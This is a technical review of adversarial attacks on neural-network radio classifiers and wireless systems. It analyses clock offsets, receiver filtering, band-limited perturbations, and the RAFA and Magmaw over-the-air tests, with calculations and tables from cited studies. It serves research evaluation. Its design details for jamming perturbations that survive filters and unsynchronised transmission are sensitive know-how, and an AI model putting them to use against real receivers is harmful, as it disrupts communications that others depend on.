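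The 2.5 parts per million is an assumed frequency mismatch between two radios running on their own oscillators. At 5 GHz, it gives an offset of 12.5 kHz. At ten million samples per second, this offset turns the phase by 0.00125 cycles per sample, or 1.28 cycles over a window of 1,024 samples.

Suppose a separate transmitter has aimed its perturbation perfectly and the gradient is about equally strong throughout the window. If the perturbation turns N times relative to the signal, then even with the best starting phase it keeps only the fraction

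|sin(πN) / (πN)|

of its first-order effect. For 1.28 turns this is 0.19. The attacker would need 14 dB more power, about 27 times as much, to restore the original effect. Other clock differences give these values:

| Clock difference | Offset at 5 GHz | Turns per window | Effect kept | Extra power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 2.5 kHz | 0.26 | 90% | 1 dB |
| 1 ppm | 5 kHz | 0.51 | 62% | 4 dB |
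| 2.5 ppm | 12.5 kHz | 1.28 | 19% | 14 dB |
| 5 ppm | 25 kHz | 2.56 | 12% | 18 dB |

The loss does not grow steadily with the frequency offset. At about 2 parts per million, the perturbation's phase rotates almost exactly once over the window, so its first-order effect nearly cancels. The long windows of RadioML 2018.01A make this problem much worse. Over 128 samples, an offset of 12.5 kHz still leaves 96% of the effect.

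The 14 dB probably overstates the loss for Sandler and colleagues' own perturbations, which were never aimed at a known phase. An offset shifts such a perturbation in frequency by 0.125% of the sampled band. This would barely change the output of a convolutional filter that covers ten samples, since the phase turns by only 4.5 degrees over those samples. The later layers combine the whole window and might respond quite differently. Adding a random frequency shift to each round of the algorithm, along with the random phase, could make the perturbation more tolerant of the offset. The experiment did not measure the loss or test the remedy.

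A jammer could also work without the cable. The relative rotation depends on the difference between the jammer's frequency and the legitimate sender's, because the receiver's frequency error rotates both signals equally. The jammer can listen to the sender and tune to its frequency. According to the table, getting within 2.5 kHz would limit the loss to about 1 dB.

When one device sends both the signal and the perturbation, they have no frequency offset from each other, so the 14 dB does not apply. An offset in the eavesdropper's clock still rotates the phase of both together. In Flowers and colleagues' simulation, an offset of 0.1% of the sample rate raised accuracy under attack by about ten points, and 12.5 kHz is slightly more than 0.1% of the sample rate used here. The cable therefore made the same-transmitter test easier for the attacker too, although it may also have protected the classifier's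 accuracy on clean signals.

### Accuracy lost without an attack

The 5.4% drop on clean signals is modest, but Sandler and colleagues would have attributed it to the attack if they had transmitted only attacked signals.

A larger change in the data can hide most of an attack's effect. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) trained networks on RML2016.10a and tested them on attacked signals from RadioML 2018.01A. They call such a difference between training and test data domain shift, and in practice it can come from a new channel, new hardware or a different noise level. They used the seven modulations found in both datasets and computed the perturbations on substitute networks.

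A network trained on clean signals misclassified 79.6% of the attacked signals from the other dataset. Random guessing among seven modulations would be wrong 85.7% of the time. Owfi and colleagues reduced the error in several ways:

| Training on the first dataset | Error with no adaptation | Error after adapting to the second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signals | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Clean and attacked signals | 66.0% | 52.0% |
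| Many kinds of attack, with meta-learning | 53.6% | 39.1% |

Meta-learning here means training the network to adjust to a new attack from a few examples. To adapt to the second dataset, the network gets ten labelled signals per modulation and many unlabelled ones, and learns to extract features that are similar in both datasets.

Adapting the clean-trained network lowered its error by 23.5 points, while adding attacked signals to the original training lowered it by 13.6. This suggests that the change of dataset caused a large part of the errors, but doesn't prove it, because the signals used for adaptation were also under attack and the network may have learned something about the perturbations from them. Every condition in the table includes an attack, so the table lacks the error on clean signals from the second dataset, which would have separated the two causes.

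Owfi and colleagues added their perturbations to stored samples, so the channel between attacker and receiver did not affect their results. These results are relevant to radio tests because an over-the-air experiment usually changes both the data and the perturbation's path at once.

### Later tests between radios

Many newer papers still use stored signals to evaluate attacks. *Dual-Domain Constraints* uses HisarMod2019.1, a public dataset, and in October 2026 *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples for Radio Signal Automatic Modulation Classification* tested its defence on the 10 dB portion of RadioML 2018.01A. A few groups have built radio testbeds, but most don't report enough to measure the gap.

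Sultana's master's thesis at the University of Houston, *Practical implementation of modulation classification and adversarial attacks* (2023), studied classification over the air with USRPs, the family of software-defined radios that includes the X300 and N200. A convolutional network, a residual network and a network combining convolutional and recurrent layers distinguished BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM. An adversary attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. Sultana reports significant drops in accuracy for all three networks and proposes a defence based on a generative adversarial network. Sultana's adviser co-wrote *Implementation of Real-Time Adversarial Attacks on DNN-based Modulation Classifier* (Shtaiwi, Hussein and colleagues, 2023), a five-page conference paper on the same subject.

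A significant drop in accuracy is hard to compare with Sandler and colleagues' result unless we know the clean accuracy over the air, the PSR at the receiver and the effect of noise at the same power as the perturbation. If the attack uses a gradient method, we also need to know how the adversary obtained the signal in advance.

In *Adversarial attacks and defenses for digital communication signals identification*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a demonstration system with three USRPs, each connected to a computer. One sends signals with perturbations already added, one classifies the modulation, and one decodes the message to check whether the perturbation damaged it. The system handles three forms of differential phase-shift keying, which encodes bits in the phase change from one symbol to the next. It can run single-step and iterative attacks, with or without knowledge of the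 target network.

Tian and colleagues report that attacks greatly reduced the original network's accuracy and that a hardened network did significantly better, but they give no figures for the radio system. Their detailed experiments add perturbations to RML2016.10a at the receiver. The system works both over the air and through cables, and running the same attack both ways could have isolated the channel's effect, but they do not report that comparison. They call for more experiments and prototypes that deal with the channel.

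Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded over 30 million samples of 21 modulation schemes at 2.36 GHz for *Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems*. They recorded outdoors, in a hallway and in a room without line of sight, at distances of 5 to 15 metres. They then trained a transformer, a network that relates every part of the input to every other part, and hardened it with adversarial training, which means training on perturbed examples.

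For the live test, Li and colleagues computed perturbations against the hardened network and transmitted them from a USRP B210 while another device sent the legitimate signals. The first column of numbers shows accuracy before hardening, without an attack. The second and third show the hardened network's accuracy with the attack added digitally and sent by radio. The last column comes from a separate test without an attack, in which networks trained at 5 and 15 metres classified signals sent from 10 metres at a different power.

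| Location | No attack | Digital attack | Radio attack | No attack, new distance and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 92.6% | 67.5% | 21.0% | 56–58% |
| Indoors, line of sight | 81.7% | 71.2% | 49.4% | 68–72% |
| Indoors, no line of sight | 83.6% | 67.9% | 50.6% | 66–68% |

The attack appeared stronger over the air, by 47 points outdoors and by 22 and 17 points indoors, although a channel should normally weaken a perturbation. But the live test also produced new recordings, and Li and colleagues give the new channel, unexpected noise and new samples as reasons for the lower accuracy.

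The last column shows how large that effect can be. Changing only the distance and power lowered accuracy by about 34 to 37 points outdoors, 9 to 14 in the hallway and 15 to 18 in the room. Losses of this size would account for roughly three quarters of the apparent gain in attack strength outdoors, about half in the hallway and nearly all in the room. The comparison is rough because the networks in the last column were trained on different data and were not hardened. In one test at a new location, accuracy without an attack fell to 21.6%, about the same as under the live attack outdoors.

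The live test did not include a run with the attacker switched off. If Li and colleagues had recorded the same signals on the same day without the B210, and again with the B210 sending noise, they could have measured the perturbation's own effect. It would also have been useful to measure the PNR at the receiver.

The same problem affects their claim about the defence. They report that the hardened network outperformed the vulnerable one by factors of 2.95 to 7.25, but these figures compare the hardened network under the radio attack with the vulnerable network under the digital attack. If the channel weakened the perturbation, the vulnerable network would have benefited too. Testing both networks on the same live recordings would have shown how much of the improvement came from the training.

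## Perturbations that survive receiver filters: low-interception waveforms, 2022–2025

Even over an easy channel, a perturbation must pass the receiver's filters. Perturbations computed on stored samples often have much of their energy outside the signal's band. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Interception Waveform*, sent perturbed signals through radio hardware and cut a leading classifier's accuracy to about 15%, but they did not test a filter fitted to the signal. *Dual-Domain Constraints* tested such a filter in simulation. Ordinary attacks lost about half their success, while an attack designed for the filter kept nearly all of it.

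### Why perturbations leave the band

A gradient attack chooses a perturbation value for each I and Q number in the window without requiring neighbouring values to be similar. Sharp jumps between samples require high frequencies, and if the values were unrelated, their energy would spread evenly over the sampled band. The legitimate signal changes much more slowly because, at eight samples per symbol, the sender's pulse-shaping filter turns each symbol into a smooth pulse many samples long.

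Training also does little to make a network ignore those frequencies, because clean signals contain almost nothing there except noise. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* that networks easily pick up high-frequency components, so an unconstrained attack readily exploits them.

Filters can remove perturbation energy at several points. If the sender adds the perturbation before pulse shaping, the pulse-shaping filter smooths it. The receiver's channel-select filter separates the wanted signal from signals at neighbouring frequencies. A friendly receiver also applies a filter matched to the transmitted pulse. An eavesdropper may not know the pulse shape, but it can measure the signal's bandwidth and set its filter accordingly.

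Suppose 60% of a perturbation's energy lies outside an ideal filter's band. The filter removes that part, leaving the perturbation 4 dB weaker. If the attacker sent a multiple of the loss gradient, the first-order effect on the classifier's loss also falls to 40%, because the removed part contributed to it too. Restoring the effect takes 2.5 times the amplitude, or 8 dB more power. An attacker who knows the filter can instead put all the power into the part of the gradient that passes. This keeps 63% of the effect at the original power, and restoring the rest takes only 4 dB more.

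After a plain gradient step, the part of the perturbation that passes the receiver filter still points in the best direction available within the band. This isn't true of the sign method or of attacks that take many steps. Those attacks compute the in-band and out-of-band parts together, so when the filter removes the out-of-band part, the rest can point in a direction the optimiser would never have produced for the band alone.

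Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, measured losses close to those in this example. They passed RML2016.10a signals and sign-method perturbations through a gentle low-pass filter with a cut-off at 5/128 of the sample rate. BPSK perturbations lost 3.8 dB, or 59% of their energy. But the filter is narrower than the BPSK signal, which lost 1.75 dB, so the perturbation became only about 2 dB weaker relative to the signal. For single-sideband AM, which lies on one side of the centre frequency, the filter hurt the eavesdropper because it removed more from the signal (9.8 dB) than from the perturbation (3.0 dB).

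For the defence, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues chose a much wider cut-off, 20/128, because it gave the best accuracy under attack. Together with added random noise, the filter raised accuracy by about 19% on average against the sign method and 18% against PGD. They measured that a filter this wide removes about the same share of signal and perturbation, so the improvement can't come mainly from a better ratio of signal power to perturbation power. Changing the perturbation's shape and retraining the classifier on filtered signals may matter more. They do not report an attack designed with the filter in mind.

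### The friend's filter and the eavesdropper's

A sender hiding its own modulation needs a perturbation that the friendly receiver can filter out but the eavesdropper cannot. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller call a perturbation imperceptible if the friendly receiver can filter it out, for example with a matched filter, so that bit errors hardly increase. Energy outside the signal's band fully meets this definition, but the eavesdropper can filter it out too.

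A signal of 128 samples, at eight per symbol and with a roll-off factor of 0.35, has room in its band for about 22 independent complex numbers. The friendly receiver reads sixteen of them, one per symbol. A perturbation confined to the remaining five or six would pass a filter fitted to the band without disturbing the receiver's symbols, provided the receiver is perfectly synchronised.

Confining a perturbation to the signal's band does not by itself place it in this gap. If its power is spread evenly over the whole sampled band, one eighth lands on the symbols. If the same power is spread evenly over only the signal's band, 74% does, about six times as much. Perturbations that survive the eavesdropper's filter therefore tend to cause more bit errors in the sender's transmission.

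### The low-interception waveform

Xie and colleagues, most of them at the China Academy of Space Technology, studied a same-transmitter attack on the residual network of O'Shea and colleagues. Their copy reached about 94% accuracy on RadioML 2018.01A. They looked for the weakest perturbation that fools the network, using a method from image recognition that adjusts direction and length separately:

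1. Compute the gradient, scale it to a fixed length and add it to a running direction.
2. If the current waveform already fools the network, shorten the perturbation by 5%. Otherwise lengthen it by 5%.
3. Add the perturbation to the clean signal and clip any value outside the permitted range.
4. After K rounds, multiply the perturbation by a factor β.

With 100 rounds and no final scaling, accuracy fell to almost zero at a PSR of about −20 dB. With the strongest earlier attack cited, accuracy was still 50% at that PSR and reached zero only at −5 dB.

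This result did not hold when noise was added after the perturbation. A search for the weakest possible perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, so noise can push the signal back across it. Xie and colleagues attribute the failure to the perturbation being too specialised as well as too weak. They therefore stopped the search after ten rounds and made the perturbation ten times larger. In simulation, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 15% at several noise levels, with a PSR of about −10 dB.

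This version keeps little of the search for minimum power. Ten changes of 5% can only shrink the perturbation to 60% of its starting length or stretch it to 163%, so the starting length and β largely determine its power. The perturbation that worked through noise had ten times the amplitude of the one that worked without it, which is 20 dB, or 100 times the power.

The design accounts for a real transmitter's permitted range of values and 8-bit resolution, but it does not limit bandwidth. Xie and colleagues expect the friendly receiver to decode the message without any special means of removing the perturbation, because the perturbation is weak. They base this expectation on the −20 dB version and did not measure the bit error rate for the stronger one.

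They used an NI USRP-2954 for the hardware test. They joined the perturbed windows into one signal, transmitted it, cut the recording back into windows and classified them. The table gives the approximate classification accuracies at high signal-to-noise ratios.

| Test | Clean signals | Perturbed signals |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 32-bit samples | 94% | 15% |
| Simulation, 8-bit samples | 80% | 22% |
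| Radio hardware | 80% | 15% |

The attack worked at least as well on hardware as in simulation. Accuracy fell from its clean level by about 58 points in the 8-bit simulation and 65 on hardware. The numbers are too rough to show that transmission strengthened the attack, but there is no sign that it weakened the attack much.

Rounding to 8 bits normally adds noise about 50 dB below a signal that uses the full range, far too little to lower a good classifier's clean accuracy by 14 points. The signals may have used only a small part of the range, or the noise added in the same simulation may have contributed to the drop.

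The paper omits most of what a reader would need to judge the channel. It does not give the distance, carrier frequency or sampling rate, or specify how the receiver was synchronised and whether the signal travelled between antennas or through a cable. The USRP-2954 has two channels, so a single unit could have sent and received with one oscillator and no frequency offset. If the cuts in the recording fell on the original window boundaries, there was no timing offset either. Flowers and colleagues found that half a symbol of timing error restored 20 points of accuracy. The test also lacks a run with random noise at a PSR of −10 dB.

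The result also does not show that the waveform survives filtering. A software-defined radio's built-in filters normally pass the whole band it samples. If the receiver sampled at the same rate as the transmitter, which would be the simplest way to recover windows for the same network, nearly all the perturbation's out-of-band energy reached the classifier. An eavesdropper with a narrower filter could have received a much less effective perturbation.

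### Constraints in frequency and time

The October 2025 paper *Dual-Domain Constraints*, from China's National University of Defense Technology, accounts for the eavesdropper's filter when computing the perturbation. If the eavesdropper applies a filter H to the signal x plus the perturbation d, the classifier receives H(x + d), so the attacker should raise the loss on that filtered input. The algorithm is PGD with an added filtering step. In each of ten rounds, it computes the gradient, passes it through H, takes the sign of every value and moves the signal a small step in that direction.

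A second constraint limits the perturbation in time. Grad-CAM scores each sample from 0 to 1 by how much it influences the network's output, and the attack sets the perturbation to zero wherever the score is below 0.6.

Both operations push some of the perturbation's energy outside the band. Taking the sign of a smooth waveform produces a square wave with new jumps, and switching the perturbation on and off adds more. The leakage was small, about 6% of the energy.

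The attacker has to know the eavesdropper's filter, H, but a sender has a good idea of it. The eavesdropper wants the signal intact, so the filter must be at least as wide as the signal's bandwidth, which the sender knows. A narrower filter would remove more of the perturbation but would also damage the signal that the classifier has to recognise.

The tests target an 18-layer residual network that classifies simulated signals from HisarMod2019.1, in windows of 1,024 samples at a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB. All attacks have a PSR of −20 dB. The filter computes a Fourier transform and keeps a 135 kHz band of the sampled 200 kHz. The fool rate is the share of correctly classified signals whose label changes under attack. Carlini–Wagner is an iterative attack that penalises large perturbations, and the minimum-power attack searches for the weakest perturbation that works.

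| Attack | Energy removed by filter | Fool rate before filter | Fool rate after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 31% | 91.9% | 41.1% |
| PGD | 27% | 97.7% | 44.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 25% | 97.0% | 45.3% |
| Minimum-power attack | 29% | 92.6% | 44.1% |
| Dual-domain PGD | 6% | 92.8% | 90.2% |

(The energy shares follow from the reported changes in PSR, which run from 0.27 to 1.59 dB.)

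The ordinary attacks lost less than a third of their energy but about half of their success. Perhaps the network was especially sensitive to the frequencies that the filter removed, or the filtered perturbation's shape was less effective against it. Testing the unfiltered sign-method perturbation at 1.6 dB less power would have separated the effect of lower power from that of the changed shape.

The fool rates after filtering also lack a baseline. The filter slightly changes clean signals too, and the paper does not report how many of those the network then misclassified. The filter alone could have caused some of the errors in the ordinary attacks' remaining 41% to 45%, which would make those attacks even less effective than the table suggests. It could also have inflated the dual-domain attack's 90% fool rate, but by no more than 41 points.

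The dual-domain attack also worked through three other common filter designs and at bandwidths of 145 and 155 kHz, with fool rates between 87.9% and 90.2%. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the exact filter, although all the tested filters were at least as wide as the signal.

The study did not transmit any signals over the air. The attack modified signals from a dataset that had already passed through simulated channels, so the perturbation itself was not subjected to fading or new noise. The paper leaves the effect of fading on the perturbation to future work.

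### The price of staying in the band

The dual-domain attack fooled the network about 5 percentage points less often than ordinary PGD before filtering, but 46 points more often after it. The 5-point gap reflects the attack's limits in both time and frequency, and the paper has no run with the frequency limit alone to separate their effects.

This loss may be small because HisarMod2019.1 has only two samples per symbol, so the signal fills about two thirds of the sampled band, compared with a sixth at eight samples per symbol. If the gradient's energy were spread evenly across the sampled band, an attacker who stayed within the signal's band would lose 1.7 dB at two samples per symbol and almost 8 dB at eight.

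Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested a band-limited attack on RML2016.10a at eight samples per symbol. Their attack adjusts the perturbation's spectrum directly and keeps the frequencies outside a chosen band at zero, though clipping the finished waveform puts a little energy back outside the band. They measured 1.7% of the perturbation's energy outside the band, compared with at least 22% for the sign method, PGD and a universal perturbation. Their band is about one and a half times as wide as a signal with a roll-off of 0.35 needs, so a tighter filter would remove more of the perturbation.

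With the same limit on peak amplitude, the band-limited attack lowered accuracy to 15.9% after 100 steps, while PGD lowered it to 20.4% after ten steps and 17.7% after thirty. The band-limited attack needed more computing time, with accuracy still at 36.2% after 40 steps, but it was no weaker in the end. The 8 dB estimate is evidently too pessimistic for this network, probably because the network's gradient is already stronger in the signal's band.

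The same researchers trained a generator to produce perturbations that a sender can add in advance, one kind for each modulation. The training included a simulated channel with a strong direct path and an echo. About 8% of the energy fell outside the band, compared with at least 44% for the other attacks. The generator beat a universal perturbation but not attacks computed for each signal. Neither test placed a filter in front of the classifier, so whether the perturbations survive one can only be inferred from where their energy lies.

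High frequencies seem to contribute more to some attacks than to others. In *Optimization of Communication Signal Adversarial Examples by Selectively Preserving Low-Frequency Components*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took finished perturbations for RadioML 2018.01A and searched for the lowest cut-off frequency at which each still fooled the network. For the sign method and three related iterative attacks, they could reduce the average amplitude by 56% to 62%, and therefore the power by roughly 80% to 85%, without lowering the success rate.

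Many of those perturbations were already far stronger than necessary, and the stronger they were, the more their amplitude fell. For Sadeghi and Larsson's attack, which already searches for the smallest sufficient step, the amplitude fell by only 8% to 11%. Such a perturbation either depends on its high frequencies or contains few of them. The experiment removed frequencies only from the perturbation and used the network's output to choose a separate cut-off for each signal. A receiver's filter, by contrast, has one fixed width and also acts on the signal.

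*Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*, a 2020 paper from the Virginia Tech group, studied the problem from the sender's side. It compared two ways of penalising a network for perturbations whose spectrum differs from the signal's. The Huber loss, which gives less weight to extreme differences, kept the perturbation in the band much better than the mean squared error, but with the same training weights it caused many more bit errors. Giving the message more weight reduced the bit errors but made evasion less effective, and the spectrum hardly changed. The group judged the spectra by eye and did not run the signals through an eavesdropper's filter.

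A sender can avoid adding out-of-band energy by filtering its signal, as in *Adversarial Filters for Secure Modulation Classification*, because a linear filter can only strengthen or weaken frequencies the signal already contains.

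## Unsynchronised transmitters in hardware tests: RAFA and Magmaw, 2023–2025

Sandler and colleagues used a cable to synchronise the radios' clocks when they tested a separate transmitter. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, and Chang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Magmaw*, tested attacks without such a cable. Their attackers run on their own clocks and don't know when the victim will transmit, but both attacks still did more damage over the air than random noise.

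RAFA attacks models that process estimates of a radio channel, and Magmaw attacks models that encode and decode messages, so neither tests a modulation classifier. The radio path is the same as for a modulation classifier. The receiver gets r = Hx + Gd + n, with an unknown phase and delay between the signal x and the perturbation d. The training methods for coping with this therefore carry over. The success figures do not, because they measure prediction errors and picture quality, and because these victims use known pilot symbols to correct the received signal. The victims also transmit, so an attacker can measure the path to them, whereas an eavesdropper with a modulation classifier usually has no pilots and does not transmit.

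### RAFA: a perturbation aimed at the preamble

Liu and colleagues' platform, RAFA, attacks two systems that use neural networks, FIRE and DLoc. For a base station that sends and receives on different frequencies, FIRE predicts the channel to a phone from the channel in the other direction, so the phone doesn't have to measure and report it. DLoc locates a device indoors from its channels to four access points with four antennas each. Both systems estimate channels from a preamble, a publicly known sequence at the start of a transmission. RAFA transmits during the preamble, so its perturbation enters the channel estimate and then the neural network's input.

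Wifi spreads the preamble over many narrow subcarriers. If the attacker sends the value v on the subcarrier with frequency f, the channel estimate changes by

v · h · e^(jφ) · e^(−j2πfΔt) + g,

where h is the attacker's channel on that subcarrier, φ an unknown angle, Δt an unknown delay and g noise. The attacker draws φ, Δt and g at random, ten times per step for FIRE, and optimises the average result, which is expectation over transformation. The perturbation is also universal, because the attacker doesn't know the victim's channel.

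The delay takes this simple form because the attacker repeats the perturbation back to back, so a timing error only shifts the pattern, as with Restuccia and colleagues' repeated waveforms. Repeating a perturbation as long as the classifier's window would also work against a modulation classifier, provided the perturbation tolerates circular shifts, as Sadeghi and Larsson's did.

In RAFA, the attacker measures its own channel h from the beacons that the base station broadcasts, rather than averaging over it. By reciprocity, the channel is the same in both directions apart from hardware effects. Whenever the channel changes, the attacker needs a new perturbation, which took 13 seconds to compute on an ordinary graphics card, too slow for a room where people are walking about. Against a receiver with one antenna, the attacker could instead keep one perturbation and correct it for each new measurement.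 With several antennas, a single waveform cannot produce the intended perturbation at all of them, so the attacker has to search for a compromise.

The target network itself does not necessarily require such frequent updates to the perturbation. Ma and colleagues computed a universal perturbation against a fingerprinting network from signals recorded in summer 2022, and it still worked about as well in January 2023. They added it digitally, so changes in the attacker's channel could not affect it.

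### RAFA on the air and in simulation

Liu and colleagues attacked only FIRE over the air, in a 10 by 7 metre laboratory with metal cupboards and other reflectors. The base station was a commercial four-antenna wifi router working in the 5 GHz band. The client and the attacker each transmitted from an Ettus X310 software-defined radio, and the two were not synchronised. The attacker stayed in one place while the client moved through sixteen positions.

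They measured how closely the predicted channel matched the true one as a signal-to-noise ratio, which was 17.8 dB without an attack. The drops in the lower two rows are calculated from the reported ratios.

| Signal sent by the attacker | Average drop | Loss of data rate |
|---|---|---|
| RAFA | 4.1 dB | 27% |
| Universal perturbation, no wireless effects in training | 1.8 dB | 14% |
| Gaussian noise | 1.9 dB | 13% |

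A universal perturbation that did not account for the attacker's channel and the unknown offsets was about as harmful as noise. This is good hardware evidence that a perturbation needs to account for the radio path. The evidence would be stronger if the same perturbation had also been fed directly into the network's input, to show how much of its effect was lost over the air.

RAFA's perturbation arrived with 4.7% of the client's power, a PSR of −13 dB. It raised the energy of the error in FIRE's prediction from about 1.7% to 4.2% of the channel's energy. RAFA therefore did not turn a tiny input error into a huge output error, whereas a successful attack on a classifier does so by changing the predicted class.

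The noise may have had lower average power than RAFA, which weakens the comparison between them. Liu and colleagues gave all three signals the same peak limit but report average power only for RAFA. Optimised perturbations tend to use most of the permitted amplitude, while Gaussian noise rarely comes near its peak. RAFA added nearly three times as much error energy as the noise did, so if the noise had only a third of the power, that alone could explain the difference. The ordinary universal perturbation is probably the better control, since it was also optimised under the peak limit and would tend to use most of the amplitude too.

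Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with recorded channels, which allow a rough comparison with the over-the-air results. With the peak limit at 25% of the average channel amplitude, the attack lowered the prediction ratio by 7.4 dB over the air. In the simulation, an attacker with access to the network lowered it by 6.2 dB, and one without access lowered it by 5.7 dB. Comparing the 7.4 dB with the 6.2 dB shows no sign that the attack weakened over the air, although the simulated test used different recordings.

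The attack on DLoc was entirely simulated. It added 0.71 metres to a median location error of 1.04 metres, compared with 0.08 metres for noise. But the perturbation had 52% of the client's power, a PSR of −3 dB. Liu and colleagues attribute the high power to the target's sixteen antennas, which the attacker must influence with only one. A modulation classifier with one receiving antenna would be easier to attack in this respect.

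### Magmaw: a generator trained for unknown messages

RAFA relies on the preamble being publicly known. Chang and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego and KDDI Research, object that this doesn't help against unknown data. A modulation classifier also usually receives unknown data. Their attack, Magmaw, targets pairs of networks in which one turns an image, video, speech or text directly into radio symbols and the other reconstructs it. The attacker doesn't know the type of message or the modulation, and has no access to the networks.

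Like Bahramali and colleagues' attack, Magmaw uses a generator that produces a new universal perturbation for each transmission. Training runs the perturbation against several substitute networks, three modulations and different coding rates. In each round it also applies these changes:

- a random phase and a random delay;
- a random rearrangement of the values among the subcarriers, because the attacker doesn't know how the victim assigns its symbols;
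- a channel drawn from 2,000 measurements that the experimenters collected by moving the attacker's antenna around.

The last step replaces RAFA's measurement of the current channel with statistics, so the generator doesn't need retraining whenever the channel changes. But the statistics come from measured paths between the attacker and this receiver. An attacker outside a building, preparing to target a receiver whose signals it has never picked up, would have to use a more general channel model. Chang and colleagues did not test how much that would weaken the attack.

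Magmaw's radio test used two USRP B210s as sender and receiver and a USRP N310 as attacker, at 2.4 GHz, in a room of about 10 by 8 metres. The PSR at the receiver ranged from −20 to −10 dB. The attack lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio of images by up to 8.0 dB and of video by up to 8.3 dB, and raised speech error to as much as 3.9 times the baseline. Networks that classified the received video, with or without sound, gave a wrong answer in 82% of attacks on average. Gaussian noise at the same PSR reduced their accuracy far less.

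Without an attack, blocking the line of sight between sender and receiver reduced the system's performance by about 5%. Chang and colleagues attribute the small change in the results under attack to this loss. They report no matching digital test, so Magmaw shows that an unsynchronised attack can work over the air, but not how much transmission weakened it.

### What timing and phase training contributed

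RAFA and Magmaw model the missing synchronisation in almost the same way, as a random phase rotation shared by all subcarriers and a delay that rotates each one in proportion to its frequency. They differ in how they handle the attacker's channel and in how much the model helped.

| | RAFA | Magmaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's channel | Measured from beacons | Drawn from earlier measurements |
| PSR at the receiver | −13 dB in the main radio test | −20 to −10 dB |
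| Effect of training for offsets | Small for FIRE, large for DLoc | Small for images |

When Liu and colleagues removed the offsets from RAFA's training, the damage to FIRE fell by only 7.5%, compared with 59.5% when they removed the attacker's channel. The offsets mattered most for DLoc, where leaving them out reduced the added location error by 73.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the four access points, where misalignment has a larger effect than at a single receiver.

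They attribute the small effect on FIRE to its preprocessing, which corrects phase and delay. But the preprocessing acts on the sum of signal and perturbation, so it cannot remove the unknown angle between them. A fuller explanation also applies to universal perturbations against modulation classifiers. Training on client channels with many different phases already covers an unknown relative phase, provided the preprocessing makes FIRE insensitive to a common rotation.

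Magmaw lowered image quality by up to 5.7 dB more than a plain universal perturbation and up to 4.9 dB more than one trained for random phase and delay. If both maxima occurred at the same power, training for these offsets contributed less than 1 dB, and most of the benefit came from the rest of the method, including the variety of messages, modulations and substitute networks.

Neither group tested a perfectly synchronised attacker for comparison, so the extra power this tolerance requires is unknown. Liu and colleagues did measure the effect of not knowing the input. In simulation, with the same peak limit and unknown offsets allowed for in both cases, a perturbation fitted to each input lowered FIRE's prediction ratio by 11.0 dB and the universal one lowered it by 7.8 dB.

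Chang and colleagues also report that Magmaw outperformed RAFA on RAFA's own targets. At a PSR of −12 dB, Magmaw lowered FIRE's prediction ratio by 3.8 dB more than RAFA did. But they had first hardened both targets with the adversarial training that Liu and colleagues proposed, so the networks had been trained against RAFA's perturbations but not Magmaw's.

Free-running clocks are also less of a problem here than they would be for many modulation classifiers. Wifi estimates a channel from training symbols that last 3.2 microseconds. If the clocks differ by 2.5 parts per million at 5 GHz, the phase turns by 14 degrees in that time, so treating it as constant is reasonable. Over the much longer window of Sandler and colleagues' classifier, the phase would turn by more than a full cycle. RAFA shows that a perturbation can tolerate an unknown phase, but it does not test a phase that rotates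 substantially within the window.

Magmaw comes closer to testing the effect of phase drift, because the victim's decoder combines many symbols and the perturbation's phase can drift between them. The training applies a single random phase angle to all symbols, yet the attack worked with separate radios. Chang and colleagues do not report the frequency offset during the test or repeat the test with a shared clock, so the effect of the drift is unknown.

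A lack of synchronisation also hinders the defender. Chang and colleagues tested a defender who knows the exact perturbation and subtracts it from the received signal. This removed the attack completely when the timing and frequency were right, but otherwise reduced its effect by at most 21%. Subtracting a waveform with a phase error of φ leaves 2|sin(φ/2)| times its original amplitude, so any error above 60 degrees makes the perturbation stronger.

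### What pilots do to a perturbation

Suppose the sender transmits a known pilot p and then a data symbol x on the same subcarrier. The attacker adds q to the pilot and d to the data. With H and G as the two channel gains, and leaving out noise, the receiver estimates the channel as

Ĥ = H + Gq/p.

It then divides the received data by this estimate. For a weak perturbation the result is

(Hx + Gd) / Ĥ ≈ x + (G/H)(d − xq/p).

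Pilot-based correction removes the legitimate transmitter's channel, H, from the signal but leaves the perturbation multiplied by G/H, where G is the attacker's channel. The angle between the two paths is still unknown, so pilots do not solve the phase problem for a separate transmitter. If the perturbation also reaches the pilots, the receiver's channel estimate, Ĥ, is wrong and adds a second error to every data symbol. When the perturbations on the data (d) and pilots (q) are unrelated and equally strong, and the symbols have constant amplitude, the total error has twice the power it would have if only the data were perturbed. RAFA relies entirely on the error in Ĥ, while Magmaw transmits continuously and so affects both pilots and data.

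A perturbation sent from the sender's own antenna travels through the same channel as the signal, so G equals H. If the sender does not perturb the pilots, the receiver removes the channel's distortion from both and gets exactly x + d. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) notes that the added perturbation does not disturb the known preamble that receivers use to synchronise, so the receiver's timing is unaffected.

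After the correction, the receiver in Chang and colleagues' test rounds each symbol to the nearest constellation point. With unit-power QPSK, a symbol has to move by at least 0.71 to be rounded to the wrong point. At a PSR of −10 dB, the perturbation's typical amplitude is 0.32, so rounding removes it from many symbols. The perturbation survives rounding only if it is stronger on some symbols than on others, or if it falls where the victim's channel has faded.

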